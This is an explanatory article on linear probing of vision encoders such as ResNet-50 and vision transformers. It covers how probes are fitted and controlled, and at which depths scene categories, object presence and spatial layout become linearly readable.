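# Linear probes of scene category, object presence and spatial layout in vision models

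## What is a linear probe, and what are scene category, object presence and spatial layout?

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regressor trained on the internal activations of a neural network whose own weights stay fixed. In computer vision, the network is usually a pretrained image encoder, for instance one trained to name the main object in a photograph. Its activations are the numbers each layer computes for an image. Researchers run labelled images through the encoder, store one layer's activations, and fit a linear map from them to some property of the images. If the map also predicts the property on new images, a weighted sum of that layer's activations is enough to recover it.

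Scene category is the kind of place an image shows. Object presence is whether an object of a given class appears anywhere in the image. Spatial layout covers where things are, how far away they are and how they are arranged. An encoder trained to name objects is not given distances in metres during training, but its layers may still make them available, and a linear probe is a simple way to test this.

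### From an image to layers of activations

A network receives a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a grid with three numbers at each position, for red, green and blue. A convolutional network transforms this grid through a series of layers, each with a set of filters. A filter is a small block of weights that covers an area such as three positions by three. At every position, the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds up the products and, in most designs, sets negative results to zero. Each filter produces a new grid, called a channel, with high values wherever the filter's pattern occurs, so a layer with 256 filters has 256 channels. Filters near the input respond to things like edges. In this report, depth means how far a layer lies between input and output. Deeper filters combine many channels and draw on a larger part of the photograph.

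*Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2015) introduced the ResNet family of convolutional networks, in which each block of layers adds a correction to its input instead of computing a new representation from scratch. ResNet-50, the 50-layer version, has 16 of these blocks in four stages. The grid of positions shrinks and the number of channels grows from one stage to the next. The last block outputs 2,048 channels on a 7 by 7 grid, or about 100,000 numbers per image. The network then averages each channel over the 49 positions and passes the 2,048 averages to a final linear classifier. This averaging is the usual form of pooling, and it preserves how strongly a pattern occurs in the image but not where it occurs.

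The vision transformer, which *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) brought to large-scale image classification, first cuts the image into squares. A 224 by 224 image gives 196 squares of 16 by 16 pixels. A linear map turns the pixels of each square into a vector, the patch token, and the network adds a position embedding, a learned vector that marks the square's place in the sequence. It also puts one extra vector in front, the class token, which corresponds to no part of the image. In every layer, self-attention updates each vector with a weighted mixture of all the vectors, and a small network processes each vector separately. Self-attention thus brings information from the patches into the class token, which is the only vector the final classifier uses.

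The vectors in a vision transformer have the same length at every layer. The base-size model of Dosovitskiy and colleagues has 12 layers and 768 numbers per vector, so the activations at any layer form a table of 197 rows and 768 columns. A convolutional layer has the neighbourhood structure of the image built into it. Dosovitskiy and colleagues point out that the vision transformer's position embeddings, by contrast, carry no two-dimensional information when training begins, and the network has to learn all spatial relations between patches.

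### The probe itself

Let x be the vector of activations that goes into the probe: the pooled channels of a convolutional layer, a class token, an average of patch tokens, or a single patch token. For scene categories, where exactly one label is correct, the probe is

p = softmax(Wx + b)

W is a matrix with one row of weights per category, and b holds one constant per category. Wx + b gives each category c a score z_c, and the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one: p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j). For 365 categories and 2,048 pooled channels, W and b together hold 747,885 numbers, and training changes only these.

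Object presence needs a different output, because a photograph can contain a chair and a bottle at once, and under a softmax a higher probability for one would have to lower the probabilities of others. The probe therefore gives each object class k its own yes-or-no classifier,

p_k = σ(w_k · x + b_k), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

where the sigmoid σ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. For a continuous measure of layout, such as the horizontal position of an object or its distance from the camera, the probe is an ordinary linear regression, ŷ = w · x + b, and training usually minimises the squared error. Such a probe can be tiny. In *From Edges to Depth* (2026), a study of one vision transformer, the probe that predicts scene depth from a patch token has 769 parameters, one for each of the token's 768 numbers and one constant.

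A yes-or-no probe divides the space of activations with a flat boundary and classifies each image by the side its activations fall on. Classes that such a boundary can divide are called linearly separable. Probes are restricted to flat boundaries because a large nonlinear classifier could learn to compute the property from almost any input, even raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about the layer being probed. A linear probe can only weight and add what the layer has already computed, which is also all that the encoder's own final classifier does.

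### What Alain and Bengio found

Alain and Bengio (2016) named the method in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network, which measure it without affecting it. They trained the probes separately from the model so that no training signal from a probe could reach the network's weights. Fitting a softmax probe is a convex problem, so the optimiser cannot get stuck in a poor local solution.

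They mainly studied a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 classes, most of them objects. They attached a probe to the input and to each of the 16 blocks, and trained every probe to predict the same 1,000 classes. They kept the probes to a manageable size by pooling each channel over all positions.

| Where the probe sits | Channels | Share of validation images the probe gets wrong |
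|---|---|---|
| Input image | 3 | 0.99 |
| Block 3 (end of stage 1) | 256 | 0.88 |
| Block 7 (end of stage 2) | 512 | 0.76 |
| Block 13 (end of stage 3) | 1,024 | 0.51 |
| Block 16 (end of stage 4) | 2,048 | 0.31 |

Between these points the error falls at every block except block 8, where it rises from 0.76 to 0.77. The overall improvement is probably not due only to deeper blocks giving the probes more channels to work with (middle column). Within one stage, from block 8 to block 13, the error drops from 0.77 to 0.51 while the number of channels stays at 1,024, and the small rise at block 8 comes exactly where the number of channels doubles.

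Alain and Bengio also probed Inception v3, a convolutional network of a different design, after about two weeks of training on ImageNet. They did not pool its activations. Some layers had hundreds of thousands, so they gave each probe a fixed random sample of 1,000, and they admitted that this favours layers with few activations to begin with. Probe error still fell smoothly with depth, as before.

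Separability does not always rise with network depth. Another experiment used a deliberately bad network of 128 layers for handwritten digits, with a shortcut around the first half. Probes in the bypassed half found no useful signal, although the network as a whole was learning. The probes on ResNet-50 and Inception v3 also predicted the same classes the networks were trained on, and training directly pushes the last layer to make those classes linearly separable. It does not do this for other properties, and some are easiest to recover well before the last layer. In *From Edges to Depth*, for example, the best layers for scene depth are the fifth to the eighth of twelve.

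### Information that is present and information that is accessible

At first sight the rise with depth looks impossible. Every layer computes its activations from those of the layer before and has no other access to the photograph. Write L for the label, h₁ for the activations at an early layer and h₂ for those at a later one. A theorem of information theory, the data processing inequality, then gives

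I(L; h₂) ≤ I(L; h₁)

where I, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another. So the later layer holds at most as much information about the label as the earlier one, and yet the probe does better on it. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a lion on the savannah, shown once as a picture and once as the raw bytes of an image file. The bytes hold at least as much information as the picture, and nobody could use them in time to run away.

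A layer can make information easier to read without adding any. For example, suppose a and b measure how much brighter than average two neighbouring patches are, with negative values for darker ones, and the label is whether the two patches deviate in the same direction. On a chart with a and b as axes, each class fills two opposite quarters, so no straight line separates them. Suppose the next layer computes four numbers: max(0, a+b), max(0, −a−b), max(0, a−b) and max(0, b−a). The sum of the first two minus the sum of the last two is |a+b| − |a−b|, which is positive exactly when a and b have the same sign. A linear probe can therefore separate the classes perfectly at the second layer, though it could not at the first and the second layer received no new information about the image.

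A poor probe score does not establish that the information is missing. In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) note that when they call a visual concept "not encoded", they mean it is not linearly encoded, and it may still be present in another form.

A good probe score also needs careful interpretation, because probes can score well on an untrained network. Alain and Bengio found that probe error fell from 8% to 2% on the activations of the random layers of a small digit-recognition network. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, fed two known variables through a network with random weights and tried to recover them by linear regression. Once the network was about 100 units wide, recovery was nearly perfect, as good as from a trained network.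 With enough varied features, random or not, a linear map can approximate almost any smooth target.

A property should therefore count as linearly accessible at a layer only when a linear probe predicts it on new images better than suitable controls do, such as the same probe on the same architecture with random weights. Even then, the result shows only that the property can be extracted from the layer. Testing whether the network itself relies on it requires other experiments.

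### Three things to mark on one photograph

A photograph shows a kitchen. A table with a bottle on it is in the foreground, with two chairs beside it. A refrigerator stands against the back wall, to the left of a window.

A scene category is a single label for the whole image, such as "kitchen". In *Places*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2016) collected these labels by showing workers candidate photographs one at a time and having them confirm or reject a single category. The Places database has over 10 million images in 434 categories, and its most commonly used subset, Places365, covers 365 of them. SUN397 is older and smaller, with 108,754 images in 397 categories according to Hugging Face's *SUN397 dataset* page. It is drawn from the database that Xiao, Hays and colleagues present in *SUN Database*, which they built when the largest available set of scene categories had 15 classes. Scene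 categories can overlap. A photograph of a kitchen that opens onto a dining room might fit either label, and Zhou and colleagues found 53 pairs of categories, including pond and lake, that their workers kept confusing.

Object presence is a set of yes-or-no labels for whether an image contains at least one object of each class, such as a chair, a bottle or a dog. The number of objects and their positions don't matter. *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes Challenge 2007 (VOC2007) Development Kit* (Everingham and Winn, 2007) describes this classification task for 9,963 images and 20 object classes. Most of the labels are "no". Only 200 of the 5,011 images for training and validation count as containing a dining table, so a probe that always answered "no table" would be right 96% of the time. VOC2007 therefore uses average precision, which rewards a classifier for ranking the images with tables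 above those without. Later results use mAP, the mean of average precision over all classes.

COCO is much larger, with 328,000 images and 91 object classes. In *Microsoft COCO*, Lin, Maire and colleagues (2014) had eight workers look for object classes in each image and accepted a class if any worker found it. They left false alarms for later stages, in which workers marked every instance and traced its outline.

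Those outlines are already part of spatial layout, which takes the most work to annotate. In the kitchen photograph, spatial layout includes the bottle's position in the image, the refrigerator's distance from the camera in metres, the directions the floor and walls face, and relations such as "the bottle is on the table" or "the refrigerator is to the left of the window". The regression probe is used to predict positions and distances, and a classifier is used for relations.

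Depth labels come from an instrument, because people cannot judge distances pixel by pixel. Silberman, Kohli and colleagues recorded NYUv2, described in *NYU Depth Dataset V2*, with a Microsoft Kinect depth camera. It has 1,449 densely labelled pairs of colour and depth images from indoor scenes. ADE20K has the most detailed outlines of these collections. In *Semantic Understanding of Scenes through the ADE20K Dataset*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2016) had a single expert outline and name everything in the 20,210 training images, including walls and floors, and used overlapping outlines to work out which object is in front. Six months later the same expert relabelled 61 of the validation images, and on average only 82.4% of the pixels got the same label as before, so no probe can be expected to match these labels perfectly.

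## How is a probe trained and checked?

Researchers choose a layer, train a probe on it, and score the probe on images not used in training. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (Odonnat, Gnassounou and colleagues, 2026) describes these steps for 15 vision transformers, probed on 18 labelled image datasets.

### From images to a fitted probe

A report on a probe should name both the layer and the point within it where the probe reads its input. Each block of a vision transformer normalises its input, applies self-attention and adds the result back to the input. It then normalises again, passes every vector through a linear map, a nonlinear function and another linear map, and adds a second time. Odonnat and colleagues record the output of all eight operations, and probes score differently on them. Most studies use only the final output of the block.

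Before the images go through the frozen encoder, they need the same size and colour scaling as the images it was trained on. Cropping needs care because it can remove a bottle at the edge of a photograph while the image is still labelled as containing one.

The stored grid or table of activations has to become one vector per image. Flattening lays all the numbers end to end. For the last block of ResNet-50, this gives 100,352 inputs, so a probe for 365 scene categories needs 36.6 million weights. Pooling by averaging reduces this to about 0.75 million weights but discards position. In *Self-Supervised Feature Learning by Learning to Spot Artifacts*, Jenni and Favaro (2018) used a compromise for AlexNet, an early convolutional network with five convolutional layers. They shrank each layer's grid before flattening it, so that every layer gave the probe about 9,200 numbers and no layer had an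 advantage from size alone. Odonnat and colleagues average the patch tokens and leave out the class token, which one of their four model families doesn't have.

The researcher next standardises the activations. For each activation x_j, they compute the mean m_j and standard deviation s_j over the training images, then replace x_j with (x_j − m_j) / s_j. They use the same m_j and s_j for the test images. Without standardisation, the penalty in the next formula would be smaller for activations with large values, because these can affect the result with small weights.

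For scene categories, fitting the probe means finding the W and b that minimise

−(1/N) Σ_i log p(y_i | x_i) + λ‖W‖²

The first term is small when the probe assigns high probability to the correct labels y_i of the N training images. The second term, the regularisation penalty, grows with the squared weights, and λ sets its strength. With λ near zero, the probe can fit chance patterns in the training images. With a very large λ, the weights shrink towards zero, and the probe's predictions reflect little more than how common each category is. Researchers usually choose λ by fitting the probe with several values, often spaced by factors of ten, and keeping the one that scores best on a separate set of validation images.

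The search for the best penalty should be repeated for every layer, since the result depends on the number of activations and how noisy they are. Odonnat and colleagues use one fixed penalty throughout. This is understandable with nearly 90,000 vision probes to evaluate, but some of the difference between any two layers may arise because the penalty suits one better.

### Dividing the images

The images fall into three sets: one to fit the weights, one to choose λ and other settings, and one to test the result. Where a dataset has no official division, Odonnat and colleagues use the same 80% of the images for training and the same 20% for testing in every run. This prevents an image from being used for training in one run and testing in another, but two nearly identical images can still be split, with one in the training set and the other in the test set.

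A probe can classify a test image correctly just because the training set contains a near-duplicate. Suppose a dataset has five photographs of the same kitchen, taken a step apart. Their activations will be close together at most layers, so a linear probe will give them similar scores. If four are in the training set, the probe can learn that activations near this point mean "kitchen" and get the fifth right without learning anything that applies to other kitchens. A probe for distance has the same problem, because the back wall is about as far away in each view. The problem is especially common with video frames from indoor scenes and with photographs from the web, which people crop, recompress and repost. The remedy is to assign each room, building or cluster of near-duplicates entirely to the training set or entirely to the test set.

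Such leaks can also distort the comparison between layers. A layer that preserves a photograph's particular details makes it easier to recognise a room again, so the leak raises its probe score more than that of a layer that has discarded them.

The best layer should also be chosen on the validation images, because the highest of several test accuracies tends to be too high. Suppose the probes at 12 layers all have a true accuracy of 80%, and the test set has 1,000 images. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 12 would on average be about 2 points too high, and the highest of 96 (eight points in each of 12 layers) about 3 points too high. Because the probes share the same test images, their errors are correlated, which makes the excess smaller but doesn't eliminate it. Odonnat and colleagues pick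 their best locations by test accuracy. They call the results an "oracle" and rightly describe them as upper bounds established after the fact.

### Why training accuracy proves nothing

A probe that classifies all its training images correctly may have learned nothing at all. In 1965 Thomas Cover worked out how many of the possible yes-or-no labellings of a set of points a flat boundary can produce. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the theorem for boundaries that pass through the origin. The constant b frees the boundary from the origin, which, as *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem* (2023) shows, has the same effect on the count as one extra dimension. For N points in d dimensions, the number of separable labellings with a bias term is

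2 · Σ_{i=0}^{d} C(N−1, i)

out of 2^N, where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. The points must be in general position, which in a plane means that no three of them lie on one line.

In a plane, d is 2. Three points have 8 possible labellings, and the formula gives 2 · (1 + 2 + 1) = 8, so a line can produce all of them. Four points have 16 labellings, of which a line can produce 2 · (1 + 3 + 3) = 14. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings a line cannot produce are those that put one diagonally opposite pair in one class and the other pair in the other class. With six points, a line can produce 32 of the 64 labellings, or half.

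In general, when N is at most d + 1, the sum includes every way of choosing from N − 1 things, so it equals 2^(N−1) and all 2^N labellings are separable. When N = 2(d + 1), the sum covers the first half of a symmetric row of binomial coefficients, so half of all labellings are separable.

A linear probe on the 2,048 pooled channels of ResNet-50 has 2,049 adjustable parameters, including the bias. With 1,000 images, it has more parameters than conditions to meet, so it can separate the images under any two-class labelling. It can fit labels assigned by coin toss as well as it fits the label "kitchen". A linear regression can likewise reproduce any 1,000 distances exactly.

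Half of all labellings are separable at 4,098 images. The share drops sharply around that point, from about 94% at 4,000 images to about 6% at 4,200. The textbook *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) notes that the drop approaches a step as the number of dimensions grows.

Real activations may not be in general position. For example, some channels may be zero for every image, or the same photograph may occur twice. *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures* (2026) points out that fewer labellings are then separable, although an exact count is harder to get. With 100,000 images in 2,048 dimensions, perfect training accuracy would be strong evidence that labels and activations are related, but measuring how well the probe does on new images would still require held-out images.

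### What to compare the score with

A held-out score can still be high for uninteresting reasons, and each control removes one of them.

The simplest baseline is random guessing, which is right 0.27% of the time among 365 equally common scene categories. When labels are unbalanced, a better baseline is to give the most common answer every time, such as "no table" in VOC2007. A random ranking of those images would get an average precision of roughly 4%, the share of images with a table. For distances, the equivalent baseline is to predict the average distance every time. A probe that reads single patch tokens should also beat the average distance at each image position, because the bottom of a photograph usually shows nearby floor or ground. A probe that only matches these baselines has learned how common the labels are, or where they usually occur.

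A second probe, trained on the pixels, tests whether the encoder was needed. Many beach photographs have a bright band above a pale one, and a classifier could use this pattern even in a very small copy of the image. A stronger alternative is GIST, a scene descriptor that Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba designed by hand in 2001. It measures the strength of edges in each direction at several scales and averages these measurements within each cell of a coarse grid, often 4 by 4. If a probe on GIST does as well as a probe on a deep layer, the property depends on coarse texture and arrangement, and the result is weak evidence of what the encoder learned. The pixel probe needs an input that keeps enough of the image. Alain and Bengio's probe on the input image failed almost completely, but pooling had reduced each photograph to its average red, green and blue.

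The random-weight control trains the same probe on an untrained network of the same architecture, which shows how much of the score doesn't depend on training the encoder. That share can be large. In the comparison that Jenni and Favaro report, a probe on a random AlexNet reached 20% accuracy on 205 scene categories, where guessing gives 0.5%. The random network should have the same number of activations as the trained one, and its probe should get its own search for λ. It is better to use several random initializations than one.

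Researchers can check a probe by shuffling the labels of the training images, which breaks the connection between the activations and the property. They then refit the probe and test it on the true test labels. The score should fall to chance. If it repeatedly stays above chance, something in the procedure is wrong. For example, test images may have influenced a setting. Repeating the shuffle many times also shows how much the score varies by luck, and the real score should lie well outside that range.

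The shuffled-label control can fail to reveal that a probe's real score depends on recognising individual rooms. When each photograph gets its random label independently, two views of the same room usually get different labels, so recognising the room doesn't help the probe as it does with the true labels.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, studied the same problem in language, where words recur. They trained probes on ELMo, a language model that computes a vector for each word in its sentence, to predict parts of speech such as noun or verb. A probe could succeed by identifying the word and memorising its usual part of speech. To measure this, they built a control task in which each distinct word gets one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps it wherever it occurs. A probe can predict these tags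 only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

| Probe and representation | Real task (%) | Control task (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, first layer of ELMo | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, first layer of ELMo | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Linear, second layer of ELMo | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
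| Linear, untrained network | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The nonlinear probe, which has a hidden layer, scores a tenth of a point higher than the linear probe on the real task and over 21 points higher on the random one. Its small advantage on the real task may therefore come from a greater ability to memorise. The linear probe also memorises a good deal. When Hewitt and Liang restricted its weight matrix to rank 10, so that it could use only ten combinations of the activations, its accuracy on the real task fell by only 0.2 points and its selectivity rose to 33.0.

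Ranking layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their order. ELMo's first layer has higher accuracy, but its second has higher selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which the probe can use as a shortcut. The second layer is barely more accurate than the untrained network, so without the control one might conclude that training had added almost nothing.

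Critics have questioned what the subtraction measures. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) agrees that probes need controls but objects that this control task is nothing like natural language, because the best possible model for it is a pure memoriser. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a different kind of probe, which scored 74.48% on random tags and so appeared to be the least selective, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper argues that the score on a control task need not depend on the probe alone, because the task is easier for any probe if the layer makes word identity easy to read. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) replaces accuracy with the number of bits needed to transmit the labels to someone who already has the activations. It takes more bits if extracting the property requires a complicated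 probe or many examples. According to the paper, this measure doesn't require the careful probe tuning that selectivity does.

Control tasks are nevertheless still used. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends them and treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation encodes the property. This overstates what selectivity shows, because a probe for refrigerators that actually responds to kitchens would also be selective.

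To apply this idea to images, a researcher must choose something to take the place of the recurring word, such as the room. Each room gets a random label shared by all its views, and those views are divided between the training and test sets. The probe's score then shows how easily it can recognise individual rooms, and how much having views of the same room in both sets would inflate the real result.

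Position in the image is the natural thing to control for when probing patch tokens. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controls for position in language models. Its probes predict whether patching a hidden state will succeed. Patching succeeds more often for states from early in a chain of reasoning, so a probe could do well using position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same random label. The other shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves the success rate there but removes any other link between states and labels. In the two models tested, the real probes beat the second control by an average of 0.28 and 0.26, on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. A scene-depth probe could be checked the same way, by shuffling the distances at each position between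 images. A probe that does equally well after the shuffle has learned only how distance usually varies with position, for example that the floor is near and the top of the picture is far away.

### When the score is too low

All these controls guard against scores that are too high. A score can also be too low for reasons unrelated to the layer, most often a shortage of labelled images. Ten images per scene category are far too few to determine the roughly 750,000 parameters of a probe on ResNet-50's pooled channels. Properties also differ in how much data they need. When Hewitt and Liang sharply cut their training set of about 40,000 sentences, part-of-speech tagging suffered little, but accuracy clearly fell on the harder task of finding the word on which each word grammatically depends. So if a probe has 100,000 images for scene categories and 500 for "the bottle is on the table", the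 gap between the two scores can't be attributed to the encoder. A simple check is to fit the probe on a tenth, a third and all of the images. If the score is still rising when all the images are used, more data would raise it further.

Poor optimisation is easier to rule out. Although the fitting problem is convex, an optimiser can stop before it reaches the solution. Odonnat and colleagues allow up to 1,000 iterations. Activations on very different scales slow the optimiser down, which is another reason to standardise them. Cover's result implies that a probe with 1,000 images, 2,048 channels and almost no penalty should reach 100% on its training images. If it stalls at 90%, either the optimiser has failed or the activations are far from general position.

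### Choosing the metric

Accuracy is the share of images the probe labels correctly. Balanced accuracy computes that share within each class and then averages over classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Average precision depends only on how the probe ranks the images. For each image that contains the object, it computes the share of images at or above that rank that contain the object, then averages these shares.

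A made-up example shows how far they can disagree. A test set has 1,000 photographs, 40 of which show a dining table, and a researcher has probes on three layers.

- The probe on layer A ranks 20 of the tables at the very top and the other 20 at the very bottom. It answers "table" for the top 20.
- On layer B, two photographs without a table come before each one that has one. The probe answers "table" for the top 120, which include all 40.
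- The probe on layer C ranks all 40 tables first, but gives every photograph a probability below one half and so never answers "table".

| Layer | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98.0% | 75.0% | 0.52 |
| B | 92.0% | 95.8% | 0.33 |
| C | 96.0% | 50.0% | 1.00 |

A different layer scores best on each metric. Layer A misses half the tables, but this barely lowers its accuracy because tables are rare. Layer B has the best balanced accuracy because its 80 false alarms are a small share of the 960 photographs without a table, but they rank so high that they greatly lower its average precision. Layer C separates the classes perfectly, and its errors come only from the cut-off at one half. Choosing the cut-off on validation images would bring it to 100%, or close to it, on all three metrics.

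## At which depth do scene categories and object labels become linearly separable?

Scene categories and object labels become linearly separable gradually rather than at one particular depth. In convolutional networks trained with labels, probe scores for both rise through most of the network, and the last layers raise scores most for the labels the network was trained to predict. No probe in this section separates its classes perfectly, so separability here is a matter of degree, measured by the probe's score on new images.

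### Five depths of a ResNet-50

Goyal, Mahajan and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling and Benchmarking Self-Supervised Visual Representation Learning*, probed ResNet-50 after its first convolution and after each of its four stages. They tested scene category on Places205, an older Places dataset with over two million images in 205 categories, and object presence on the 20 classes of VOC2007. Like Jenni and Favaro, they shrank each layer's grid so that every probe got an input of similar size, about 8,200 to 9,200 activations. This left 64 channels on a 12 by 12 grid after the first convolution and 2,048 channels on a 2 by 2 grid after stage 4. The probes could therefore still use coarse position, which Alain and Bengio's pooling had removed.

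Goyal and colleagues used a different kind of linear probe on each dataset. On Places205, they trained a linear classifier by gradient descent, with the same schedule at every depth. On VOC2007, they fitted a linear support vector machine for each object class. Its boundary is also flat, but is placed to leave a wide margin between images with the object and images without it. They tuned the penalty separately for each class. They warn that gradient descent can converge very slowly and that a longer schedule can change the scores significantly, so small differences on Places205 call for some caution.

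The compared networks share an architecture but differ in training. One learned ImageNet's labels, another learned those of Places205, and a third kept its random initial weights. A fourth learned to solve jigsaw puzzles made from ImageNet photographs. Each photograph is cut into nine squares and shuffled, and the network has to identify which of several thousand possible shuffles was used. This training is called self-supervised because the correct answers come from the images rather than from human labels.

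| Training | Labels probed | First convolution | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet labels | Places205 (accuracy, %) | 14.8 | 32.6 | 42.1 | 50.8 | 52.5 |
| Places205 labels | Places205 | 16.7 | 32.3 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | Places205 | 15.1 | 28.8 | 36.8 | 41.2 | 34.4 |
| None (random weights) | Places205 | 12.9 | 16.6 | 15.5 | 11.6 | 9.0 |
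| ImageNet labels | VOC2007 (mAP, %) | 24.5 | 47.8 | 60.5 | 80.4 | 88.0 |
| Places205 labels | VOC2007 | 28.2 | 46.9 | 59.1 | 77.3 | 80.8 |
| Jigsaw puzzles | VOC2007 | 27.1 | 45.7 | 56.6 | 64.5 | 57.2 |
| None (random weights) | VOC2007 | 9.6 | 8.3 | 8.1 | 8.0 | 7.7 |

Whether a network was trained on objects (ImageNet) or scenes (Places) makes little difference to probe scores up to the end of stage 2. Right after the first convolution, the Places network leads by 1.9 points on Places205 and 3.7 on VOC2007, but at the end of stages 1 and 2 the two networks are within 1.5 points of each other on both datasets. Their scores diverge in stages 3 and 4.

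### What the last stage adds

The change from stage 3 to stage 4 depends heavily on how the model was trained. Goyal and colleagues also probed for ImageNet's 1,000 classes, using the same procedure as for Places205, which gives a third row of comparisons.

| Labels probed | ImageNet network | Places network | Jigsaw network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places205 | +1.7 | +7.6 | −6.8 |
| VOC2007 | +7.6 | +3.5 | −7.3 |
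| ImageNet | +7.6 | −6.5 | −11.5 |

The last stage adds 7.6 points to scene-category accuracy in the Places network but very little in the ImageNet network. On object presence, the ImageNet network gains more. The contrast is clearest on ImageNet's labels, where the Places network's probe accuracy falls from 58.2% at stage 3 to 51.7% at the last stage, probably because that stage specialises in telling places apart.

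The same ordering appears in AlexNet, though the differences are smaller. In its last convolutional layer, scene accuracy falls by 1.2 points with ImageNet training and rises by 1.3 with Places training, while mAP on VOC2007 rises by 3.4 points with ImageNet training and 2.5 with Places training. Results on COCO, which has 80 object classes instead of 20, also agree with VOC2007. The last stage of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 raises COCO mAP from 60.5% to 68.5%.

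The training photographs also affect probe accuracy, even when the network is trained without labels. Goyal and colleagues trained jigsaw networks on ImageNet and on YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs. For probes on VOC2007, pretraining on 14 million ImageNet images worked as well as pretraining on 100 million from YFCC, but for probes on Places205, one million YFCC images were enough to match the 14 million from ImageNet. They suggest that ImageNet resembles VOC2007 because both centre on objects, whereas YFCC is closer to Places205 because both show whole scenes.

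The last stage of the jigsaw network lowers accuracy on every set of labels, and more training data doesn't prevent this. With 100 million YFCC photographs, the score still drops by 7.4 points on Places205 and 8.5 on VOC2007. Solving the puzzle requires knowing how pieces fit together, and the layers closest to that task seem to lose some of the information that distinguishes a kitchen from an office.

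The jigsaw network's fall in accuracy comes from the puzzle task rather than the lack of labels, since other networks trained without labels improve in the last stage. Goyal and colleagues list a self-supervised ResNet-50, trained to tell every photograph apart from all the others, whose Places205 accuracy rises from 42.1% to 45.5% in that stage, although its probe used a different training procedure. Later methods show the same rise on object labels. BYOL, for example, trains a network to give similar representations to two altered versions of the same photograph. *Seeing the Whole in the Parts in Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2025) reports that its ImageNet accuracy rises from 52.6% one stage before the end to 64.1% at the end.

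### Do scene categories become separable before objects?

The ImageNet network reaches 80% of its final Places205 score by the end of stage 2, but only 69% of its final VOC2007 score. This gap is weak evidence that scenes become linearly separable first, because Places205 is scored by accuracy and VOC2007 by mAP, and the same fraction of the final score need not mean the same progress on both. The probes also had very different amounts of training data, with over two million images for scenes and 5,011 for objects.

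ImageNet and Places205 allow a fairer comparison, since both have one label per image and Goyal and colleagues used the same metric and procedure for both. At the end of stage 1, the scores on the two are almost equal. The ImageNet network gets 32.6% on scenes and 33.3% on ImageNet's classes, and the Places network gets 32.3% and 31.7%.

After that, the order depends on the network. By the end of stage 3, the ImageNet network has reached 97% of its best scene score but only 90% of its best score on ImageNet's classes. The Places network has reached 88% of its best scene score, while its score on ImageNet's classes has already peaked. In each network, scores level off first on the labels it wasn't trained on. This is poor support for a general rule that scene categories become separable earlier than objects. However, ImageNet labels name only the main object, so the comparison is weaker evidence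 about small objects, such as a bottle on a table.

### What a random network already separates

A probe on the untrained, randomly initialized ResNet-50 classifies 16.6% of Places205 images correctly at the end of stage 1, against about 0.5% for guessing. After the first convolution, the untrained network is only 1.9 points behind the one trained on ImageNet, so most of the probe's accuracy there doesn't depend on training. The gap grows to 16 points at the end of stage 1 and 43.5 at the end of stage 4, partly because accuracy on the untrained network falls with depth.

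For object presence, the network with random weights does little better than chance. An average VOC2007 class appears in about 7% of the images, so a random ranking would have an mAP of about 7%, and the random network never gets above 9.6%. Colour and texture at random scales and angles may be more useful for recognising a beach than for finding a bottle. A shortage of data could also explain part of the difference between scenes and objects, because the VOC2007 probes have more activations than training images, which makes it hard to find a weak signal spread over many activations.

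The choice of penalty can also make a random network look worse than it is. Kutluozen and colleagues tested this with DINOv3, a vision transformer trained on images without labels. With a fixed penalty, linear regression on the trained network explained 88% of the variance in object positions. Random weights did worse, partly because their activations vary less, so the same penalty restricts them more. With a tuned penalty, the random network reached 66%. Goyal and colleagues tuned the penalty on VOC2007 but used one fixed training schedule on Places205, so 16.6% may underestimate how well random weights can do on scenes.

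### Cues that work early, and scenes that need objects

In 2001 Aude Oliva and Antonio Torralba, the designers of GIST, proposed an account of how a scene could be recognised without first identifying any object in it. They described the overall shape of a scene, which they called its spatial envelope, by a few properties:

- Naturalness separates scenes with irregular outlines, such as forests, from built ones full of straight horizontal and vertical edges.
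- Openness is high when there is a visible horizon and little encloses the view, as on a beach.
- Roughness measures how fine and complex the main elements are.
- Expansion is high when parallel lines converge in the distance, as they do along a street.
- Ruggedness measures how far the ground departs from a flat horizon, as in the mountains.

They estimated these properties as weighted sums of edge strengths at different scales, directions and positions, which is very close to a linear probe on an early layer. Averaging the first filters' positive responses over part of the image measures how strong each kind of edge or colour is there. A probe can then give a positive weight to long horizontal edges in the middle of the picture and a negative weight to dense vertical texture. These weights already distinguish a coast from a forest fairly well, and with colour channels the probe can also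 use blue at the top and sand at the bottom.

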